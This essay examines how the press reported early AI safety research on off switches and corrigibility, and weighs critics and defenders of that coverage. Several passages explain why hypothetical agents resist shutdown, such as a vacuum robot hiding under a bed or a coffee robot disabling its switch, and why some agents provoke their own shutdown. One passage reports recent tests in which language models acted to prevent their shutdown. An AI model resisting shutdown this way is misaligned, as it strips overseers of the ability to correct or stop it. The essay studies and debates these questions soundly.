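# How the press reported early AI safety research on off switches, and what the reports got wrong

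## The off-switch problem and the press, 2014 to 2017

The shutdown problem in AI safety research is how to design a machine that people can switch off, and that neither prevents them from doing so nor tries to cause its own shutdown. The "off switch" can be anything that lets a person stop the machine, from a button on its back to a typed command. Between 2014 and 2017 a few researchers in Oxford, London and Berkeley wrote mathematical papers on this problem, about idealised machines that nobody had built. Newspapers and technology sites reported some of these papers as the invention of a "kill switch", often alluding to a robot uprising.

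It is hard to judge those reports without a little of the theory. A household robot supplies most of it.

### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A robot vacuum cleaner's program, for example, detects walls, furniture and dirt through sensors and chooses whether to drive, turn, vacuum or empty the container. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function instead of specifying an action for each situation. The reward function gives the agent a numerical score, such as one point for each gram of dirt it picks up. The agent tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earned more points. Training produces a policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

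Much depends on the reward function, which is easy to get wrong. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) repeat a textbook example in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which first circulated in January 2015. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects and can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. Its owner wanted a clean floor and should have rewarded that. With an ordinary vacuum cleaner, the obvious remedy is to turn it off.

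### Why a machine without fear might resist

A more capable robot could predict what people will do and plan around them. Suppose it expects to collect 10 more grams of dirt this afternoon, but there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. If it stays in the open, its expected score is half of 10, or 5. If it drives under the bed, out of reach, it loses one gram's worth of cleaning time on the way, so its expected score is 9. A program that always takes the action with the highest expected score goes under the bed. It does this because the robot can't collect dirt while it is off, not because it feels fear or wants to live.

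In March 2008, eight years before the headlines about kill switches, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told other researchers at a conference in Memphis that a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because a robot that is off plays no more games. It would also copy itself onto other computers and steal resources, and would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", according to the transcript he later posted (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

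The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Designers may build an agent that places no value on its own survival, he wrote, but under a fairly wide range of conditions it will still have a reason to survive, because a future goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent is still around to work on it. Survival is then an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word for such goals, "drives", because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns, for example, without having a drive to do it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers in 2014.

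Many people rejected the argument. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled listeners who stood up red in the face, and critics who called the idea anthropomorphic or said that it held only for evolved creatures. The vacuum cleaner calculation is a fair answer to both complaints, since it assumes only a system that picks actions by what they will accomplish. It does not establish that any particular trained system works that way, and there are exceptions even among systems that do. Omohundro mentions the unusual case of a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, and Bostrom points out that software able to copy itself has little reason to protect any one body. The argument therefore applies only to capable planners with goals that reach into the future, which no household machine was in 2014.

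### What "Corrigibility" asked

Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues turned the argument into a formal problem at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system that has no incentive to resist when its makers try to correct mistakes in its goals. They called such a system corrigible. It would tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it built did the same.

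They took shutdown as the simplest case and set five requirements for the agent's utility function, which is a scoring of outcomes (the paper involves no training, so there is no reward to learn from). The agent should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent the press;
3. have no incentive to cause the press;
4. build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
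5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design is to give the agent points for shutting down on command. Soares and colleagues proved that this fails if the score is too low or too high. In the vacuum cleaner example, let *s* be the score for an obedient shutdown. Staying in the open is worth 5 plus half of *s*, and hiding is worth 9, so the robot hides whenever *s* is below 8. Suppose it could also knock over a lamp, which would bring the owner running to switch it off for certain. That is worth *s*, which is more than carrying on quietly is worth whenever *s* is above 10. An agent that scores too well from shutdown therefore has a reason to do damage until somebody stops it. At exactly 10, the robot gains nothing by either avoiding shutdown or causing it. The less the robot loses by hiding or making trouble, the closer to 10 the score has to be.

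Real agents would not come with a known number, so the paper examines a general method for finding it, which Armstrong had devised and which goes by the name of utility indifference. On shutdown the agent receives a correction that depends on its earlier action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here $U_N$ is the score for the normal task, $U_S$ is the score for shutting down properly, and $E$ is an expected value. When someone presses the button, the correction adds the score the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down on command, and it will not give up any of its score to change the odds of a press.

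The correction has two other defects. First, because it cancels every loss from a bad shutdown, the agent has no reason to put any effort into keeping shutdown working. If it writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines, it has no reason to make them stop when someone presses the button. Second, the agent can have a reason to cause its own button to be pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating expectations might fix this second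 defect. The first looked harder to them, because it follows from cancelling the losses.

They said they had not found a solution. They also wrote that programming a simple machine to stop at the press of a button is easy, and that they did not expect anyone to use their methods to "literally attach shutdown buttons to real agents". The button was a toy model, simple enough to analyze mathematically, and they hoped to learn from it how to remove the incentive to deceive or resist in general. They had trouble defining even "shutdown", because an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if all its machinery stopped at once. Researchers still start from this paper. In January 2026, Nayebi (2026) restated its five requirements as the definition of corrigibility.

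### A small group of authors

Researchers at four institutions did nearly all of this work. Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. He wrote "Corrigibility" with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In 2016 he wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million, according to Business Insider. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. That November, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues posted "The Off-Switch Game", which concerns a machine that is unsure what its owner wants. They published it at a conference in 2017.

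The papers overlapped in subject and sometimes in authorship, but they addressed different problems. "Corrigibility" is about an agent that already has a fixed goal and can plan, while "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) is about what an agent learns when people keep interrupting its training. MIRI described the 2016 paper as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, and the 2015 work on utility indifference as an attempt to formalise another.

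### The warnings, the letter and the Go match

By the time those papers appeared, readers had been hearing about dangerous AI for two years, mostly from famous people. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a joint article in The Independent, prompted by the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They complained that hardly anyone was working on those risks outside a few non-profit institutes, such as the Oxford institute and MIRI. The headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the one computer scientist among the four.

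In October, Elon Musk answered an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by saying that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. Another of his remarks spread more widely, and Kedmey (2014) put it in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk's call for international regulation of the technology appeared in that article's last paragraph. In December, the BBC asked Hawking about improvements to the software that helped him to speak, and he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) reported.

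The open letter of January 2015 is much milder than any of this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark led, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and made it public on 12 January. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long. It notes steady progress in AI, suggests that an end to disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its only words for danger are "potential pitfalls". It does not mention extinction, and it proposes no law and no halt to research. Hawking and Musk signed it, and Musk soon afterwards gave money for such research. The other signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, the heads of several industrial laboratories, Omohundro,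 Bostrom, Russell, Orseau and the four researchers who wrote "Corrigibility". More than 8,000 people eventually joined them.

The off switch does appear in the longer document attached to the letter. Russell and colleagues discuss job losses, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and software verification. They sum up the problem of control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" In one paragraph near the end, they explain that a system pursuing a task would have reason to avoid being switched off, cite "Corrigibility", and call further work on the subject tractable and useful. Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues rejected.

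In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one, as Hassabis (2016) recorded in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. Tens of millions of people in China followed the games live, by Google's count. Across Asia the match pushed North Korean threats lower in the news, according to the Associated Press' *Google's AI program beats human Go champion in final match* (2016). DeepMind became a household name, and less than three months later its name appeared on a paper about interrupting machines. Some reporters linked the paper to AlphaGo. TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that safe interruptibility was under development as part of the system that had won at Go, although the paper is theoretical and concerns reinforcement learning agents in general.

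The World Economic Forum's website covered the same paper that June in a report by Myers (2016), *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*. But Orseau and Armstrong had assumed the switch existed and asked how to ensure that a learning agent does not learn from repeated interruptions to prevent or seek them.

A headline like that raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether it was inaccurate, and how badly. The second is who introduced the inaccuracy, since the phrase "big red button", which appears in many of the reports, comes from the paper's own abstract. The third is whether the coverage affected what the public believed, what funders and lawmakers did, or how researchers understood the problem, which a report's accuracy doesn't determine.

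## Critics and defenders of the coverage

People were arguing about such headlines before "Safely Interruptible Agents" existed. In January 2015, within days of the open letter, Erik Sofge wrote in Popular Science that other journalists were lying about it. Ariel Conn in 2016 and Zachary Lipton in 2017 also argued that bad reporting does harm. Fewer people openly defended the coverage. The case for it rests mostly on the actions of scientists and their institutes, who gave interviews, sent out press releases and collected the cuttings.

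### The letter and its headlines

Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a report for the technology site CNET, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". He wrote that such a machine was decades away but that experts were already working to prevent the worst. He described their letter as a pledge to coordinate progress in AI so that it does not grow beyond humanity's control. According to the BBC's headline, experts promised to rein in AI research.

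Neither description fits the letter. The signatories recommend more research but pledge nothing. The word "control" appears only once, in the name of the engineering discipline control theory, and "superintelligence" does not appear. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Sofge called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Statt did, however, quote the letter's main recommendation word for word, two paragraphs below his reference to the supercomputer.

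Other outlets covered the letter without mentioning enslavement. The science news site Phys.org ran *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) on the same day, with a photograph of a humanoid robot above a calm first paragraph. CIO gave its story a dull headline, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, but reported just below it that the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", which is close to what Statt had written.

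Both reporters could have found that idea in the last pages of the longer document attached to the letter. There Russell and colleagues quote the plan of a Stanford study, which includes the question of whether "we could one day lose control of AI systems" and face superintelligences that would threaten humanity. They also quote a panel of AI researchers who were sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid, sustained self-improvement by machines. They defend the research much as one would defend home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. So CNET's headline misdescribes the letter, but Statt did not make it up. It is a lurid and one-sided description of a few paragraphs in the attachment.

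Sofge also got the emphasis wrong. He interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to both texts, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. Selman told him that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written about little else. Sofge concluded that the institute wanted researchers to explore the question of runaway AI, but without "any particular urgency". Then Musk announced a gift of $10 million for the institute to hand out as research grants, and spoke in a video of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". Sofge added a note to his article, admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence immediately. He had taken the view of two well-placed people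 for the view of everyone behind the letter, much as the reporters he attacked had done with Musk and Hawking.

### Lies, haste and clicks

Sofge thought these mistakes were deliberate. "They are lying to you," he wrote of many journalists. He also wrote that technology reporters were getting the story "wrong on purpose" in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a Slashdot post advertising his article under the name malachiorion (2015). His evidence was that neither CNET nor the BBC quoted anyone who had worked on the letter, and that such stories were filled out with old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

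That is good evidence of haste, but it doesn't show that reporters lied, which would require them to have known better. Sofge himself called the thin reporting a tactical decision "whether conscious or not". The institute also made reporting harder. About 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan for the conference behind the letter, and the organisers did not tell the press beforehand or release a full list of attendees afterwards. Reporters could still have telephoned, as Sofge did.

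Habit explains some of the coverage. Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You*, an earlier complaint, gives examples from ordinary robotics, where no researcher had mentioned any danger. The Telegraph had announced "Terminator-style self-assembling robots" over a story about tiny cubes that wobble towards one another. Gizmodo had called a humanoid robot "Definitely Terrifying", although it was unarmed and built for a rescue competition. A headline writer who compares wobbling cubes to the Terminator is probably using a stock reference to get attention, not trying to deceive anyone about AI safety research.

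Lipton, then a doctoral student in machine learning in San Diego, explained why the formula succeeds. In *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on Approximately Correct, the blog he had founded, he recalled writing for a data science site where articles on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, drew roughly ten times as many readers as other articles. Lipton wrote that "charlatans" met this demand because few journalists had the technical background, few academics had the desire or talent to write for the public, and anyone who understood the techniques could earn an enormous salary in industry.

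Besides reporters, Lipton criticized companies such as IBM that published lists of "AI influencers" who had contributed nothing to the field, and futurists whose predictions journalists repeated without qualification. He also praised some writers, including Jack Clark, formerly of Bloomberg, and Katyanna Quach of The Register. One reader answered that he was making "a mountain out of a molehill", because the mainstream press consistently distinguished today's narrow systems from a hypothetical general intelligence. Lipton replied that most of the coverage was "rubbish", though neither he nor the reader had counted any articles.

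### Errors that reassure

Many of the reporters' errors were not alarmist, which suggests that clicks were not the only cause. In *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, Conn (2016) criticized two essays in the online magazine Slate, neither of which was about killer robots. She was writing for the website of the Future of Life Institute, so she had a position to defend.

One of the essays, by the science writer Michael Chorost, played down the danger and argued that people should let AI evolve without interference from safety researchers. He reasoned that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, so it cannot want to harm people or fight off their resistance. An AI that did want things would have to develop a moral sense to survive among humans, who punish bad behaviour. Conn replied that a word processor marks spelling mistakes without wanting anyone to spell well, and that a robot that ranks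 its destination above its route will go around an obstacle without caring whether it arrives. Conn added that punishment often teaches children how to avoid getting caught.

A robot vacuum cleaner that hides under the bed to avoid being switched off doesn't need feelings to do so. If resisting shutdown required feelings, the off-switch papers would have had little to solve. On this point, which those papers depend on, Chorost's reassuring essay was therefore further from the truth than a headline about a robot uprising, because the headline does describe a machine that resists.

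Conn was less convincing on another of Chorost's objections. He had written that a superintelligent machine would need time and resources before it could invent anything that destroys humanity. She answered that it might do this without people noticing, and when she asked how, she wrote "We don't know". That may be a reason to study the question, as she went on to say, but it doesn't refute him. After her rebuttal, Scientific American quoted Chorost's passage about wants and punishments in an article against AI doomsday scenarios.

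Conn also objected to how the other essay, by Adam Elkus in Slate, treated Stuart Russell. Elkus had argued that the real question was which humans should decide the values that machines obey, and that Russell had neglected it in favour of the engineering. According to Conn, Elkus based this criticism on fragments of a single interview. In a talk at the physics laboratory CERN that January, Russell had listed among the "obvious difficulties" that "values differ across individuals and cultures". Elkus had also advised Russell to "brush up on his A.I. History", apparently unaware that Russell had co-written the field's standard textbook.

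Elkus thought that teaching human values to machines would be hard, and Conn agreed. She objected to a reporter's failure to check what a scientist believed before attacking it. So the critics were complaining about more than alarm. Reports on the off-switch problem can mislead in either direction, and a reader who learned from Slate that machines feel nothing and so cannot resist was no better informed than one who learned from a headline that they were about to rebel.

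### From a bad story to a damaged field

Critics argue that bad stories frighten readers or make them think less of the researchers. The researchers then lose standing, and donors, investors and students keep away. Critics also argue that such stories lead the public and politicians to focus on the wrong problems. No single critic set out the whole argument in one place.

Yoshua Bengio, who ran a machine learning laboratory in Montreal and had signed the open letter, gave the most drastic warning about fear. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (Popular Science, March 2015), he said that people in his field worried about "fear-mongering". Some "crazy people" believed the claims of extreme danger, he said, and "might take people like us as targets". He was describing a risk and did not mention any attack. Dileep George, another signatory, concluded more mildly that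 researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference "between Hollywood and reality".

The coverage could damage the reputations of both AI developers and safety researchers. Stories about machines that enslave mankind make the people who build AI look reckless, and Krakovna had wanted the letter to present them as "a community of responsible people". Elkus's essay made a safety researcher look ignorant. Conn thought this would also increase public fear, presumably because readers would conclude that nobody competent was working on the problem. Slate published an interview with Russell two days after Elkus's essay. Conn found the interview reasonable, but she wrote that scientists rarely get such a chance and that by then the article has planted "seeds of doubt". That is plausible but hard to test, because she cited no reader who changed their mind about Russell.

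The claim about money is the easiest to compare with events. Conn said that if the public develops a distaste for a line of research, raising money for it becomes much harder. The field received Musk's $10 million in the same week as the headlines that Sofge attacked. Musk had been warning about AI for months, so the headlines probably did not prompt the gift, but they did not prevent it either. AI in general was also attracting investors. The article with Bengio's remarks raised the prospect of losing them, but also reported that as many as 170 start-ups were working on AI.

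Lipton's evidence suggests the opposite. A consultant commented on his post that clients now came with inflated expectations of AI, and blamed popular science coverage. By September 2018 Lipton was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, the Guardian had reported his complaints, and he was warning a conference about opportunists who made overblown claims while billions of dollars went into AI start-ups, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018). Bengio worried that coverage would scare money away, while Lipton worried that it attracted too much of the wrong kind. Both could be right about different stories, so bad coverage may not always cost the field money, since a report that makes AI look dangerous may put off a donor while one that makes it look miraculous may draw in an investor.

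The last step, crowding out, is where Lipton's argument is strongest. When a reader asked him what harm misinformation did, he answered that people worry about sentient machines and overlook three problems that already exist:

- algorithms that discriminate when they make decisions about people;
- workers who lose their jobs to automation;
- recommendation software that picks whatever gets the most clicks, for which he gave Facebook's trouble with fake news as the example.

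He wrote that if voters do not understand the systems that affect their lives, politicians will not argue about those systems clearly, and a democracy cannot regulate them well. He compared the situation to the years before the financial crisis, when the press failed to explain the derivatives market. Cartoonish reports about string theory seemed relatively harmless to him, because string theory does not affect anybody's job.

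Selman and Sofge had a similar list in mind in 2015. One of Sofge's examples was a mortgage lender whose software digs so deeply into an applicant's data that it breaks privacy law. These critics all assume that public attention is scarce, so attention to robot uprisings leaves less for problems like mortgage software. That's a natural assumption, but none of them offered evidence for it, and someone who starts by reading about the Terminator may go on to read about mortgage software.

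### The case for crude reports

The defence of the coverage is easiest to see in a report with a bad headline. The full headline of the Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) includes the words "We'll need an AI kill switch". The opening describes scientists developing such a switch and "ensuring that humans will always stay in charge", which is far more than Orseau and Armstrong had shown. But a few paragraphs down, the report quotes their paper on an agent that learns to avoid interruptions, "for example by disabling the red button". Readers who got that far learned the main idea, that a button is not enough if the machine can learn to work around it. The report also included Orseau's remarks to the BBC that "It is sane to be concerned" but that nothing in the present state of knowledge required anyone to be worried.

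The BBC had also interviewed Noel Sharkey, an AI specialist at the University of Sheffield who had no part in the paper. According to the Monitor, he thought a kill switch was important but said it would be "even better" if a program could notice that it was going wrong and stop itself. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun producing racist and sexist messages. He called such self-monitoring "a really enormous scientific challenge". Tay is an odd example to set beside the paper, since Microsoft simply took it offline. Still, Sharkey alerted the audience to a real limit of the approach, since an off switch only helps if somebody notices the fault in time to use it.

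Sharkey welcomed the research, which doesn't show what he thought of the headlines. But his appearance counts against one of Sofge's complaints. In January 2015, according to Sofge, the BBC quoted nobody who had worked on the open letter. In June 2016 it quoted an author of the paper and an independent expert, so its reporting had improved at least on that measure.

Researchers had also changed their approach to the press. The Future of Life Institute had kept reporters away from its conference, but the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) issued a press release about the interruptibility paper and listed a contact for interviews at the end. The release is plainly written and does not mention a kill switch, a red button or an uprising. Its main example is a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. When the rover strays out of bounds, they shut it down, carry it back and restart it. Nobody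 will do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it. Another example is a delivery vehicle that its owners do not fully trust, which should not learn to behave differently when someone is watching.

Armstrong wanted attention because, he said in the release, AI safety was so new that there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". At most a few dozen people worked on the subject, so a story in a national newspaper could reach more machine learning researchers in a day than a conference paper would in a year. Even a crude story might do so if it named the paper.

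The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), a shorter version that the institute's parent body published on 8 June, suggests that a better press release could have prevented some of the crudeness. Its editors cut the examples of the rover and the delivery vehicle. They kept Armstrong's remark that "any agent has a natural tendency to avoid changing its current values", which he had illustrated by saying that people would not willingly adopt an alien system of values. "Natural tendency" suggests an urge, just as Omohundro's "drives" did. A reporter with only the short version had no everyday example to use, and had a quotation that sounds like a description of a machine defending itself.

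The Future of Life Institute does not seem to have regarded the 2015 coverage as a disaster. In the institute's announcement of the letter, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) listed "sample media coverage" that included the BBC, CNET and the Telegraph, with no warning about their accuracy. In the next newsletter, *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) reported that outlets "around the world" had featured the letter, then went straight on to Musk's gift. These lists are compatible with Krakovna's alarm, since an organisation can dislike a headline and still welcome the readers. However, they are weak evidence that the coverage helped, because organisations routinely collect their press cuttings.

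The public warnings led at least one person to read further. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) described entering AI research in Zurich "unequivocally excited" and then growing uneasy as the concerns of "economists, philosophers, and the mass media" sank in. He spent months trying to work out whether his unease was justified. Critics of the coverage could cite him as someone troubled by loose talk, while defenders could argue that it led him to take a question seriously. He is a single case, however, and he lists the mass media last among his influences.

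### The facts in dispute

Some of this quarrel is about taste, and no evidence will settle whether a Terminator joke is beneath a serious newspaper. But the two sides also rely on different beliefs about matters of fact:

1. **What readers remember.** Sofge's case depends on the headline being what stays with people. The defence of the Monitor's report depends on enough of them reaching the sentence about the disabled button.
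2. **Where the alarm came from.** Sofge blamed journalists. Musk's video and the Stanford passage came from the letter's own backers and authors, and the "red button" from Orseau and Armstrong.
3. **How common the bad reports were.** Lipton believed that they outnumbered the good ones by far, and his reader believed that the press generally got the main distinction right.
4. **Whether the coverage made people more afraid.** Fear of AI might have been much the same without it, given decades of films and the fame of Hawking and Musk.
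5. **Which way the money moved.** Conn expected bad journalism to make research harder to fund. A defender would expect even clumsy publicity to bring in donors who had never heard of the subject.
6. **Whether worries compete.** Lipton's argument requires that concern about machines escaping control reduces concern about discrimination and jobs. If people who worry about one tend to worry about the others as well, most of the harm he described disappears.

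## The view that papers and headlines shared the wrong worry

Sofge, Conn and Lipton wanted better reports, but other critics thought the research itself addressed the wrong danger. Yann LeCun saw no reason why a machine would defend itself. Alan Bundy worried more about stupid machines than clever ones, and Adam Elkus worried about who would decide what machines should value. If these critics were right, even an accurate article about the off-switch papers would have led readers to worry about the wrong problem.

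### Instincts and coffee

LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and had helped to revive deep learning. In September 2015 a reporter for Tech Insider, a site run by Business Insider, asked him by email about common misconceptions. Business Insider published his answers in *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He expected some machines to have emotions, but not necessarily human ones: "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." Asked about science fiction, LeCun complained that Hollywood gave its machines caricatures of the worst human drives, such as greed and the desire to dominate. "AIs will not have these destructive 'emotions' unless we build these emotions into them," he wrote, and he didn't see why anybody would.

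LeCun was discussing films and feelings and never mentioned an off switch. Russell made the opposite case in June 2016, without naming LeCun, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He described a robot told only to fetch coffee. Like the vacuum cleaner under the bed, it can't do its job while it is off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. Russell argued that the robot needs no survival instinct, because its interest in survival is a "logical consequence" of having a purpose.

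Three years later, Russell (2019) quoted LeCun's remarks in *Human Compatible* and replied that the machine will have such "emotions" anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective its makers do build in.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "emotion". LeCun had told Tech Insider that emotions come from instinctive drives and "the anticipations of rewards". By that definition, an agent that predicts its own reward and acts on the prediction already has something like an emotion, and the coffee robot needs only this kind of prediction to resist being switched off. LeCun's denial holds for an instinct to survive whatever the task, but not for a plan in which surviving is one of the steps.

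In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) restated his position that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. In a Facebook argument afterwards, Bengio asked him to respond to the coffee example. LeCun answered that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. He is right, and this is a useful objection to Russell's claim about "any" objective, because a machine with short, finite tasks has much less to protect. But he concedes that the robot has a reason to resist on the way to the café, which is when somebody might most want to stop it. A robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee never finishes the job, so its reason to resist never disappears.

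LeCun had a better argument, about engineers. In a Facebook post that he marked as not really serious, he wrote that robots could take over the world only after "many stupid engineering mistakes" (reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). He compared such a robot to a car with no brakes and an enormously powerful engine "that you can't turn off". The off switch does appear in this argument, as something that any competent designer would include.

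Soares and colleagues had agreed that fitting a switch is easy. They could not work out how to keep a capable planner from having a reason to interfere with it, a problem that car brakes don't pose because a car doesn't plan. A designer could therefore fail at this without being stupid. But their agents were idealised, with a fixed score for every outcome, and LeCun could reasonably doubt that anybody would build a powerful machine that way. Much of the dispute depends on whether that doubt is right. The off-switch papers were premature if engineers will discover the problem in weak machines and fix it as they go, but if it stays hidden until machines are good at planning, somebody has to work on it beforehand.

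In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported tests in which language models acted to prevent their own shutdown, although nobody had set out to give them a survival instinct. This counts against LeCun's claim in its simplest form, that machines will not defend themselves unless someone decides to build that in. But it does not establish Russell's explanation, that a machine resists shutdown because it works out that it can't finish its task while it is off. The models may instead be imitating the human writing they learned from, which is full of people who do not want to die and fictional computers that refuse to be unplugged. LeCun could reply that the models' makers had built in the instinct by accident.

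### How an interview got into a technical paper

LeCun's remarks to Tech Insider were also cited in the research itself, which nobody at the site is likely to have planned. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says in its introduction that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments. It cites the interview, under the name of the reporter, Guia Marie Del Prado, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it with a self-preservation incentive. For the opposing view, it cites Omohundro and Russell's article in Scientific American, which it condenses to "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

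They then built a mathematical model to test these arguments and found that the answer depends on how sure the robot is about what its owner wants and how sensibly the owner uses the switch. Much of the question came from two pieces of popular writing, an edited email interview and a magazine column.

LeCun had denied that machines would have "instincts" and destructive "emotions". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attributed to their source the broader claim that machines would have no reason to resist shutdown, which is much easier to refute with a coffee robot. LeCun's later comments suggest that he would have defended something close to this claim, but he had not made it in the interview. Here researchers changed a claim from a news site, whereas critics of the coverage usually describe newspapers distorting researchers' claims.

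The quotation from the press interview gave the four researchers someone to argue against, but it would be too much to say that the interview caused their research. Russell, one of the four, had been making the coffee argument himself, and they describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem in "Corrigibility".

### Machines that are too stupid

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) thought that people were worried about machines being too smart when the real danger was machines being too dumb. He dated the essay 15 June 2016, the same month as many of the "kill switch" headlines, but he was answering warnings from Hawking, Musk and others. Bundy did not rule out human-level AI, but he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect it soon.

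His evidence was how little the famous machines could do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but needed a person to move its pieces on a physical board, and AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones. People see such a machine do one difficult thing, assume it is clever in general, and trust it where they should not. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it has no information about. Misplaced trust of this kind usually puts individuals at risk rather than humanity.

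Bundy made one exception, for a machine that controls weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a system of satellites and lasers, known as Star Wars, to destroy Soviet missiles just after launch. It would have had to act within seconds, too fast for any person to check. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but people were there to call off the retaliation. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that Star Wars would probably start the war it was supposed to prevent.

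Bundy makes the shutdown problem look remote, because none of these machines resists anybody. But he also makes the ordinary off switch look more important. The missile example is a strong argument for one, because the danger comes from leaving a person no time to use it. His own remedy, a program that detects when it can't handle a situation and asks for help, also depends on somebody being able to take over.

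Russell agreed that the stupidity of AI systems had protected people so far, but expected that to change. He imagined a household robot looking after hungry children when the refrigerator is empty. The robot notices the cat, understands its nutritional value but not its sentimental value, and cooks it. Bundy could use this robot as an example for his side, since it fails to understand something the children know. Russell would point out that it is competent enough to catch and cook a cat. They differ over how quickly machines will gain abilities, and whether machines will come to understand what people care about just as quickly.

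Bundy's forecast of a "zoo" of different machines, each clever in a narrow area, has held up poorly. A single language model can now write software, discuss a medical diagnosis and solve mathematical problems. His warning about misplaced trust does not depend on the forecast, since a machine that can do many things gives its users more opportunities to trust it too far.

In 2018, Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, dismissed robot revolt as a distraction. Russell also rejected the cinema's version, calling the theory that spontaneously evil machines will send out armies of killer robots "just silly" in a Scientific American article. The same article describes a coffee robot that might exterminate people who get in its way. That robot is only trying to fetch coffee, not acting out of malevolence, but people die in both stories, so a headline writer in a hurry could easily miss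 the difference in motive.

### Whose values, and whose button

Elkus accepted that machines might one day be able to follow human values. In *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (Slate, 2016), the essay that Conn attacked for misreading Russell, he asked which humans would choose those values. Supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders would not give a machine the same instructions. Psychologists had also found that many results about "human" behaviour came from experiments in rich Western societies and did not hold elsewhere.

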